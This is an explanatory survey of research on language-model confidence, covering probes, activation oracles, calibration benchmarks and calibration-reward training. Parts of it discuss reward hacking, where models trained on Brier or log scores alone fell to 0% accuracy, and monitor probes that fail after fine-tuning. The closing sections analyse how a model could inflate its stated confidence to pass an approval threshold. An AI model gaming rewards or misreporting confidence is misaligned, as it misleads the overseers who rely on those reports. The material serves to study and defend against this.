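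**Steering.** The team took 25 correct answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. The difference is a direction for confidence. While the model rated other answers, they added or subtracted a multiple of this direction in the activation at one position and layer. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. The same change had no effect one token after the line break or at the token just before the answer began.

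**Patching.** Next, they replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the input no longer identified the answer. The model's confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it brought back none. Restoring the colon in late layers brought back nearly all of it, but this is less informative because the model's output comes directly from that position.

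Noising replaces an activation with an average over 100 other cases. Doing this at the line break or the colon partly disrupted the confidence report, which indicates that the model normally uses these activations. Noising the token after the line break again made no difference.

**Swapping.** The activation at the line break might describe the answer's content instead of the model's confidence in it. To test this, the team moved activations between questions. Moving one from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case lowered the model's confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between cases of similar confidence, which controlled for the disruption that any foreign activation causes. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the activation must carry information about confidence that transfers between questions.

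**Attention blocking.** Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases, mainly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed it in about 20%, in the earlier layers 22 to 28.

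These experiments indicate that information about confidence moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, so it doesn't carry all of the information. With the original long prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them. When the team blocked every later token from attending to the answer, the output changed in 70% of cases. Letting only the line break attend to it reduced this to 40%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe the stored confidence as the main route but not the only one.

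The patching and swapping results held up on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, although some swaps there worked in only one direction. They also held up in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Noising the line break had no effect in Magistral Small, which could get information about confidence from other places. That information built up along the written reasoning and was richest at its last token, so a probe for a reasoning model may work at the end of the reasoning as well as after the answer.

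### More than token probabilities, but not necessarily more accurate

The stored confidence contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues used a linear regression to predict stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. The six together accounted for 10% of the variation (R-squared). Adding the activations at the line break accounted for a further 38%.

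They interpret the extra information as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. That is plausible, but the result shows only that the activations predict the confidence the model will state. In the same experiment, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than mean token log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Part of the extra information could be bias, such as a tendency to trust certain kinds of answer.

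*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference clearer by studying when models decline to answer. In the first round, four models had to choose one of four options for each of 1,000 difficult factual questions. The researchers recorded the chosen option's probability after temperature scaling, which they call calibrated confidence, and also asked the models to state their confidence. In the second round, the models could abstain.

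Calibrated confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second round far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times as large as any other predictor's. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for calibrated confidence, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

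To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence at the last token before its answer. Without steering, the model abstained on 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the real answer options, and 26% to a change in how the model decided whether to abstain at a given level of confidence.

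The size of this effect is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears, because the steering direction probably contains some plain preference for or against the abstain option as well as confidence in the answer. The team built the direction by comparing cases in which the best option was far more probable than abstaining with cases in which the two were close in probability.

A model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain can still use it poorly. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. A cutoff on that confidence would probably have removed many more errors for the same number of abstentions.

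GPT-4o also applied thresholds unreliably when the prompt specified them. When told to abstain below 46% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a calibrated confidence of 80%, according to a model fitted to its choices. A system that needs a fixed threshold should therefore apply it outside the language model, which requires access to the confidence value.

In this study, Gemma's activations just before it chose an option held a good deal of information about how confident it would be, but little about whether it would be right. Probes trained on these activations predicted confidence with a peak R-squared of 0.39 for stated confidence and 0.58 for calibrated confidence. Probes trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at best, compared with 0.62 when calibrated confidence itself was used as the predictor.

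A probe may therefore read the model's confidence accurately even when that confidence is misplaced. If the hospital's model learned an outdated limit for the antibiotic, it may be 95% confident in the wrong dose. A perfect probe for stated confidence would report 95%, and the pharmacist would have no reason to check. The probe's output would be faithful to the model but not calibrated to the facts. Recalibration can lower the reported confidence for all such answers together, but it can't pick out the wrong ones if the activations don't distinguish them.

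The figure of 0.59 comes from questions designed to be hard and a probe that read the activations before the model had committed to an answer, so it is not a general limit on correctness probes. The probes for clicks and tool calls, which were tested on different tasks and read activations at different positions, did much better.

What a probe can find also depends on the token position it reads. In the trivia study, activations just before the answer accounted for about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break after the answer. The multiple-choice model had processed all the answer options by the end of the prompt, so it could assess them earlier. The same kind of probe found almost nothing at the last token of the question, before the options.

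### Activation oracles

A probe predicts only the property that its training labels mark. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer open questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. An auditor could ask it, for example, whether a model has learned something that it doesn't state in its output. The oracle's answers come with no measure of reliability, so the auditor also needs a confidence for each answer. This confidence is the probability that the oracle has read the other model correctly, which is separate from the probability that the other model is right about the world.

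Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways to obtain an oracle's confidence in a guessing game. Each target model had learned one of twenty secret words and would give hints about it but never write it. For each trial, they sent the target a prompt such as "Hint me" and recorded its activations at the last ten tokens. They rescaled these vectors, added them to the oracle's own activations at ten placeholder tokens, and asked the oracle for the secret word. Twenty words, 100 prompts and three phrasings of the question gave 6,000 trials for each of four oracles, which had 8 to 27 billion parameters.

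The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word in the oracle's free answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 samples at temperature 1 | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
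| Probability of the word among the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The number that the oracle wrote was useless on all four. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues recovered a useful signal by asking the same question and reading the probabilities of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high". The signal was in how much probability the labels other than "very high" received. "Very high" was nearly always the most likely label, so an auditor who saw only the oracle's choice would learn almost nothing.

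They compare this with two 2026 studies of ordinary language models. Yuan and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict whether an answer was right when the model's written confidence barely predicted it. Miao and Ungar found that the direction in the activations for written confidence was almost unrelated to the direction for correctness. A developer who steers or reads the written-confidence direction by mistake would change or measure only how confident the model sounds.

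Scoring the twenty candidates worked best because it excluded all other words. In free text, the oracles often answered "secret" or "password", or copied a word from the question. In a third to a half of these failures, the right word still had the highest probability among the twenty candidates, so the oracles had extracted more from the activations than their free-text answers showed.

An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates to score. For that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by the agreement among twenty sampled answers. Tuning the sampling temperature on five known secret words brought this measure's calibration close to the best they found. With more labelled examples, the rescaled probability of a single answer did about as well with one sample instead of twenty. All four oracles were trained with the same recipe, so whether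 the ranking of methods would hold for others is unclear. A secret word is also much easier to mark right or wrong than a description of a hidden goal.

### New tasks and updated models

A probe's calibration, like that of a rescaled token probability, depends on which questions its labels came from. A probe can also learn features that predict correctness on only one task. On exam questions, for example, it might learn that the model is weak in law and strong in biology, which improves AUROC on the exam but doesn't help with tool calls. Subramani and colleagues trained and tested their estimators on the same task each time, so their results don't show that one probe could serve a whole system. Semantic entropy probes do better than other probes on unfamiliar question sets, which suggests that the choice of label affects transfer, but they may still be poorly calibrated on a new task.

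The best layer to read can also change. One of the oracles named the secret word in 41% of cases from activations three quarters of the way through the target model, but in only 6% from activations halfway through. Another oracle worked best with activations from a quarter of the way through. A developer who moves to a new model or task may therefore need labelled cases to find the best layer again.

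Model updates create a further problem because a probe's weights fit the activations of one version. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then left the probes unchanged while updating the models. The probes detected safety-related properties such as harmful requests and personal data, not wrong answers. Combining models, probes, updates, layers and repeated training runs gave 2,520 tests. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

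Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to reduce the memory and computation it needs, did little damage to the probes. Large drops occurred in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, depending on the method, and no probe fell below an AUROC of 0.70. Fine-tuning was far more harmful. Duan used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and found large drops in about 43% of tests, and in 54% when the developer had quantized the model first. After fine-tuning of either kind, 14% of the probes fell below 0.70. The type of probe also mattered, with large drops in 57% of tests of personal-data probes and 8% of tests of the most stable probe.

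The information usually survived in a different form. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cases, and they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair, which needed no labels, was to run the same prompts through the old and new versions, fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and pass the mapped activations to the old probe. Of the 216 probes in that test, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard for success was lenient, requiring a repair only to recover half the loss or bring AUROC above 0.70, but the average results were better than that. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned almost exactly to their original level.

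Developers can also predict which probes are likely to fail after an update. Duan trained a model to rank probes by this risk, using facts available before the updated version is tested, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, using this ranking to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

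These repairs may work less well for correctness probes, because an update can change which answers the model gets wrong. Labels for personal data stay valid, since an update doesn't change what a prompt contains. Mapping the new activations onto the old ones would restore the old probe's reading, but that probe was trained on the old model's errors. After fine-tuning, a developer would therefore need to grade a fresh sample of the new model's answers, even if the realigned probe still ranks the old test cases correctly.

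Training can also produce models on which probes fail, so a low risk estimate from a probe does not prove that an output is sound.

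## Confidence stated in words: its accuracy and how it is trained

Any model that writes text can state how confident it is, and a monitor can read that statement without access to activations or token probabilities. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, and believed they were the first to obtain calibrated confidence in this form.

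"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" used 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, partly because GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ so much from people's that it could not just copy human expressions of doubt. Each GPT-3 answer was labelled with the percentage of problems of the same subtype, such as subtraction with a given number of digits, that GPT-3 got right. These labels were crude. An easy product like 10 × 10 could get a low percentage because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. Fine-tuning used about 10,000 labelled answers, all to addition and subtraction problems.

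The model was tested on other kinds of problems. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the answer's token probability (0.374) or a constant confidence (0.341). On multiplication and division, the stated percentages scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than the token probability (0.104). Calibration therefore transferred only partly. The model was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers, where its median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% on the training problems.

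### How accurate are current models?

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model chose one of four options and wrote a probability from 0 to 100. Guessing at random and reporting 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

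A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the top models, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by reporting 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved that score by 0.04. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, for which a constant report would score 0.208, so varying their confidence improved the score by 0.10. The volunteer seems to have been better than the models at recognizing which answers were doubtful, though one person is a small sample.

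Models also have to state confidence in answers they find by searching documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six companies on 41 invented questions about finance and insurance, with three attempts at each. In one condition the model received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other it had to find them among irrelevant files. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were correct. With the irrelevant files added, it reported at least 90% confidence in 118 answers. Its confidence in those averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were correct.

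Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. In the easier condition, the 97 answers it rated at 90% or more had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. Another 20 answers had an average confidence of 86%, but only 65% of them were right.

These gaps may be overstated. The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Across the six models in the harder condition, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. Three attempts at each of 41 questions also provide much less evidence than 123 separate questions would.

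In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested whether models judge themselves better after working on a problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first saw only the question and estimated their chance of solving it. They then answered with written reasoning. Finally, they saw the question again with their own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Kale used 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

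| Model and task | ECE before answering | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

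Answering first usually helped, most clearly for Claude on mathematics. On logic puzzles, though, Claude became less calibrated and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Kale attributes this to false certainty created by long reasoning. Another possible cause is that Kale stopped every output at 450 tokens, which may have cut off some of the reasoning before it reached an answer.

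Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Stated confidence was highest when the model had invented a fact or misused a theorem, averaging 84% before it answered and 76% after. It was lowest when the model reasoned incorrectly but invented no facts. A monitor that relies on stated confidence would therefore get the weakest warning about fabrications.

Unfamiliar subject matter hurt calibration more than an unfamiliar language did. When Kale translated the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, ECE rose by at most about 0.05. On 201 new questions about local events in the Marathi news, ECE after answering was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude, and neither model's AUROC exceeded 0.62. The local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways, so unfamiliar subject matter may not account for the whole gap.

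### Why studies disagree about overconfidence

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points in Sánchez's document search. These results don't establish that one company trains cautious models and the other doesn't, because GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence depended on the task. On Sánchez's easy chart-reading quiz, it reported an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Its confidence was almost the same in the document search, but its accuracy was lower. On the chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 reported 89.3% confidence and was also right 97.1% of the time, so it was underconfident.

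This pattern is called the hard-easy effect, and psychologists have long observed it in people. A harder task lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so overconfidence grows with difficulty. For the same reason, very easy tasks produce underconfidence. Whether a study finds a model overconfident or underconfident therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

In the life-table task of Michael and colleagues, models guess an age at death. The task measures the effect well because the true probabilities are known. For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 7 points on average in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 in models trained to reason before answering. ECE was 0.150 for the chat models and 0.037 for the reasoning models. Reasoning models may thus adjust better when a question is obviously hard, such as a request to guess a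 lifespan within one year, than when a hard puzzle looks easy.

The answer format and the grading also affect measured calibration. With four options, a model that recognises it is guessing can state 25% confidence. The stronger models did this on ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, but their guesses were right more than 25% of the time, so they were scored as underconfident. An open question has no obvious default of this kind. A grader that rejects correct answers, as Sánchez's did, lowers measured accuracy without changing stated confidence, so every model looks more overconfident than it is.

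### Why tests and training discourage doubt

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is never worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is why models still invent answers after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

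Kalai and colleagues compare a model that admits when it doesn't know with an otherwise identical one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher, so developers who select models by test results will favour it. Adding a few tests for invented answers won't change this while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench.

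Their remedy is to change how the main tests are scored. Suppose a test should reward an answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. Answering is then worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. A model with a 70% chance of being right about an antibiotic dose would gain 0.4 points on average by answering under the 1-point penalty, and lose 0.2 under the 3-point penalty.

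This rule teaches a model when to answer, but a model whose confidence exceeds the threshold can still state any percentage. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the same gap, because the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the result in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so many could not be answered from the text. Training with the usual reward raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. Afterwards, ECE and the Brier score were both 0.37 and AUROC was 0.50, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by reporting 100% confidence every time.

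### A reward that favours honest reports

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on the stated confidence q as well. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$R = Y-(q-Y)^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A confident correct answer earns nearly 1, a confident wrong answer costs nearly 1, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

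$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. In theory, the training doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. Training on the Brier score alone reduced a model's accuracy from 9% to 0%, and training on the logarithmic score alone also reduced accuracy to 0%. Calibration error was nevertheless low in both cases, with an ECE of 0.05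 for the Brier score and 0.005 for the logarithmic score.

Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score can replace the Brier term if it has a suitable weight. The logarithmic score is unbounded, and adding it to the correctness reward can favour deliberate errors. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, honestly reported at 50%, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer reported at 0% earns 0. The honest answer earns more only when its probability of being correct is above about 0.65.

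Training with the Brier reward is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The table compares RLCR with other sources of confidence on the questions used for training and on six other sets of questions.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
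| Correctness reward only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same model, probe on the last layer | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same model, second model trained to judge it | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task with little loss of accuracy. Token probabilities still separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better there (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.69), although their absolute values were useless without recalibration. On the other tasks RLCR had the best AUROC, but its ECE of 0.21 is too high for an order program that compares the stated confidence with a fixed threshold. Using a second model to judge the answers gave nearly as good calibration, but required training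 and running another large model.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that is written differently but is algebraically identical. For a stated confidence q, it pays 2q − q² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model with that accuracy could achieve a low ECE by always reporting 36%, but its Brier score would be 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, so its stated confidence also helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% before training to 4% afterwards.

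A confidence stated at the end of an answer comes too late to change the reasoning that led to it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a separate version of the model to write an uncertainty marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. In training, a correct answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. A small probe then used the activations around the first marker to determine whether to search for documents. On the development questions, this triggered a search for 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% with the model without this training. The marker doesn't give a probability to weigh against the cost of a lookup, but it can trigger a search while the model can still use the result.

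### Teaching a wider range of confidence

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards if they can calculate a suitable confidence for each training answer. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) asked a model each of 20,000 questions 100 times and grouped the matching answers. They then used the answer key to learn how often groups of a given size were right. For example, if groups with 90 of the 100 samples were right 70% of the time, an answer from such a group would count as 70% likely to be right. They converted each probability to one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and trained the model to write the phrase after its answer.

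The trained model needs no repeated sampling in use. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MMLU exam questions, AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.55 when the untrained model stated its confidence and 0.65 for a semantic clustering method that used 20 samples. But accuracy fell from 61% to 53% after training. It fell less, by 1 to 4 points, in the other three combinations of model and question set. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the training data can include wrong answers, which the model learns to give as well as to doubt.

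Distillation also shares a weakness of repeated sampling, because a wrong answer that the model gives in all 100 samples gets the same training label as a correct answer that it gives in all 100.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that calibration rewards have a different problem, which is that models rarely state low confidence before this training begins. They sampled ten answers to each training question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses reported a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, so there are few chances to reinforce a lower number.

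They show this with the gradient, which determines how strongly each training step changes the model. Let π<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model writes confidence value i, η<sub>i</sub> the raw score behind that probability, u<sub>i</sub> the expected reward for the value, and J the average reward over all values. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, but reports 95% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 60% in the other. Training gives a push of about 0.0012 toward 60%, the better report. If the model reported the two values equally often, the push would be about 25 times as large.

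When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its stated confidence among a few high values, which corrected the average without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39 points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 10 points lower.

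Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.6, so each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate, so the targets stay calibrated while distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

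Without rebalancing, 61% of these targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the same number of examples for each target value. They train the model to imitate the target confidence in all answers but the reasoning only in correct ones. This avoids teaching the model to give wrong answers, which is a risk with distillation.

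The table shows averages over eight mathematical test sets similar to the training data and eight sets of other questions. ECE is on the same scale as above.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

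CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods in the study, without lowering average accuracy. Used alone, it lowered AUROC on unfamiliar questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so the reinforcement learning was still needed. With both, ECE on those questions was still 0.18. The training experiments used mostly small models, so they don't show how much the largest commercial ones would gain. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

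### When the report decides what happens

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the forecaster gains nothing else from the report. Suppose the hospital's order program places an order when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise sends it to the pharmacist. If the model's true probability of being correct is 0.7, its expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 when it reports 0.7 and 0.22 when it reports 0.8. If the model gains more than 0.01 from having the order placed, it does better by reporting 0.8.

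With a gain of b for passing a threshold τ, the expected reward from the report is

$$-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)+b\cdot \mathbf{1}[q\ge\tau]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the report reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A model with p below τ does best either by reporting p or by reporting exactly τ, and the second is better when b exceeds (τ − p)². With τ = 0.8 and b = 0.04, every answer with a probability above 0.6 gets a report of at least 0.8. The order program would then place orders that are only 61% likely to be correct, and their reports would look the same as an honest 0.8.

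A developer could easily create such a gain by accident, for example by training the agent with 1 point for each correct order it places and nothing for orders that go to the pharmacist. At p = 0.7 the expected gain from passing the threshold is then 0.7 points, seventy times the Brier penalty. Deducting points for wrong orders removes the incentive to exaggerate. Under the rule t/(1−t), a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points, so placing the order at p = 0.7 would lose 0.5 points on average. The incentive comes from a difference between the model's reward and the hospital's benefit.

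Economists and computer scientists studied this problem in human experts before language models could state a confidence. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how to restore honesty with a payment that cancels the expert's stake in the decision. In the hospital example, the developer could give the model the same b points when the order goes to the pharmacist. This works only if the developer knows b, and Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert will misreport when the estimate of the stake is uncertain.

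Another failure occurs when the report determines which outcomes anyone observes. Suppose an adviser estimates the chances of success for two treatments, and the hospital uses the one with the higher estimate and scores the adviser only on that one. Treatment A works in 60% of cases and treatment B in 10%. With honest reports, the hospital uses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser claims that A works in 5% of cases, the hospital uses B, and the expected score is 0.09. The adviser gets a better score for recommending the worse treatment, and nobody tests the false claim about A.

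*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises what theorists have proved about such cases. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule in a broad class keeps advisers honest when the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that strictly honest forecasts require the decision-maker to choose at random, with some chance of taking every option. Choosing treatments at random can be unacceptable, but random choice may be unnecessary for a dose, because a pharmacist can look up the correct figure whether or not the order went through. The developer would have to check some of the blocked orders as well as the completed ones, since otherwise the model could avoid being scored by reporting low confidence.

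*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) offers a solution without random choices. The adviser receives the decision-maker's payoff plus a small proper score for the forecast about the chosen action. If the best action is always worth at least Δ more than any other, and the score can never add more than Δ, the adviser can't gain by steering the decision towards an action that is easier to forecast. The decision-maker must know Δ in advance, and gets an accurate forecast only for the action taken.

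These theorems describe forecasters who maximise their expected reward. A language model may not, and the theorems alone don't show that any model inflates its confidence to get an action approved. The models that fell to 0% accuracy are evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a flaw in a confidence reward, though that flaw was in the training reward. A bonus for passing a threshold would be another such flaw, and models would probably learn to exploit it easily. They already often write high numbers, so the lack of variety that slows training towards honest low reports would not slow training towards 0.8.

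A deployed model whose training included no such bonus would have to infer from its instructions that a high number gets its action approved, and then change its report for that reason. A developer can test for this by asking the same questions with and without the threshold in the prompt. If reports just above 0.8 become more common when the prompt includes it, while accuracy stays the same, the model is responding to the consequences of its report.

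## What is lost when confidence is withheld, and why it is withheld

Even an honestly reported confidence level is useful only if it changes what somebody does with the output. The simplest example is deciding whether to check the output before using it.

Suppose an output is correct with probability p, an error that nobody catches costs L, and a check costs C and catches every error. Leaving the output unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, so a check is worthwhile when

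$$(1-p)\,L > C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the hospital's model drafts 1,000 doses, with a calibrated confidence of 0.98 in 800 of them and 0.60 in the other 200. A pharmacist's check counts as a loss of 1 and a missed error as a loss of 8, so the rule is to check every draft with a confidence below 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

On average, the 800 drafts contain 16 errors and the other 200 contain 80. If each check counts as 1 and each missed error as 8, the total is 96 × 8 = 768 when nothing is checked and 1,000 when everything is. Checking only the 200 brings the total to 328, with 200 for the checks and 16 × 8 = 128 for the errors missed in the 800.

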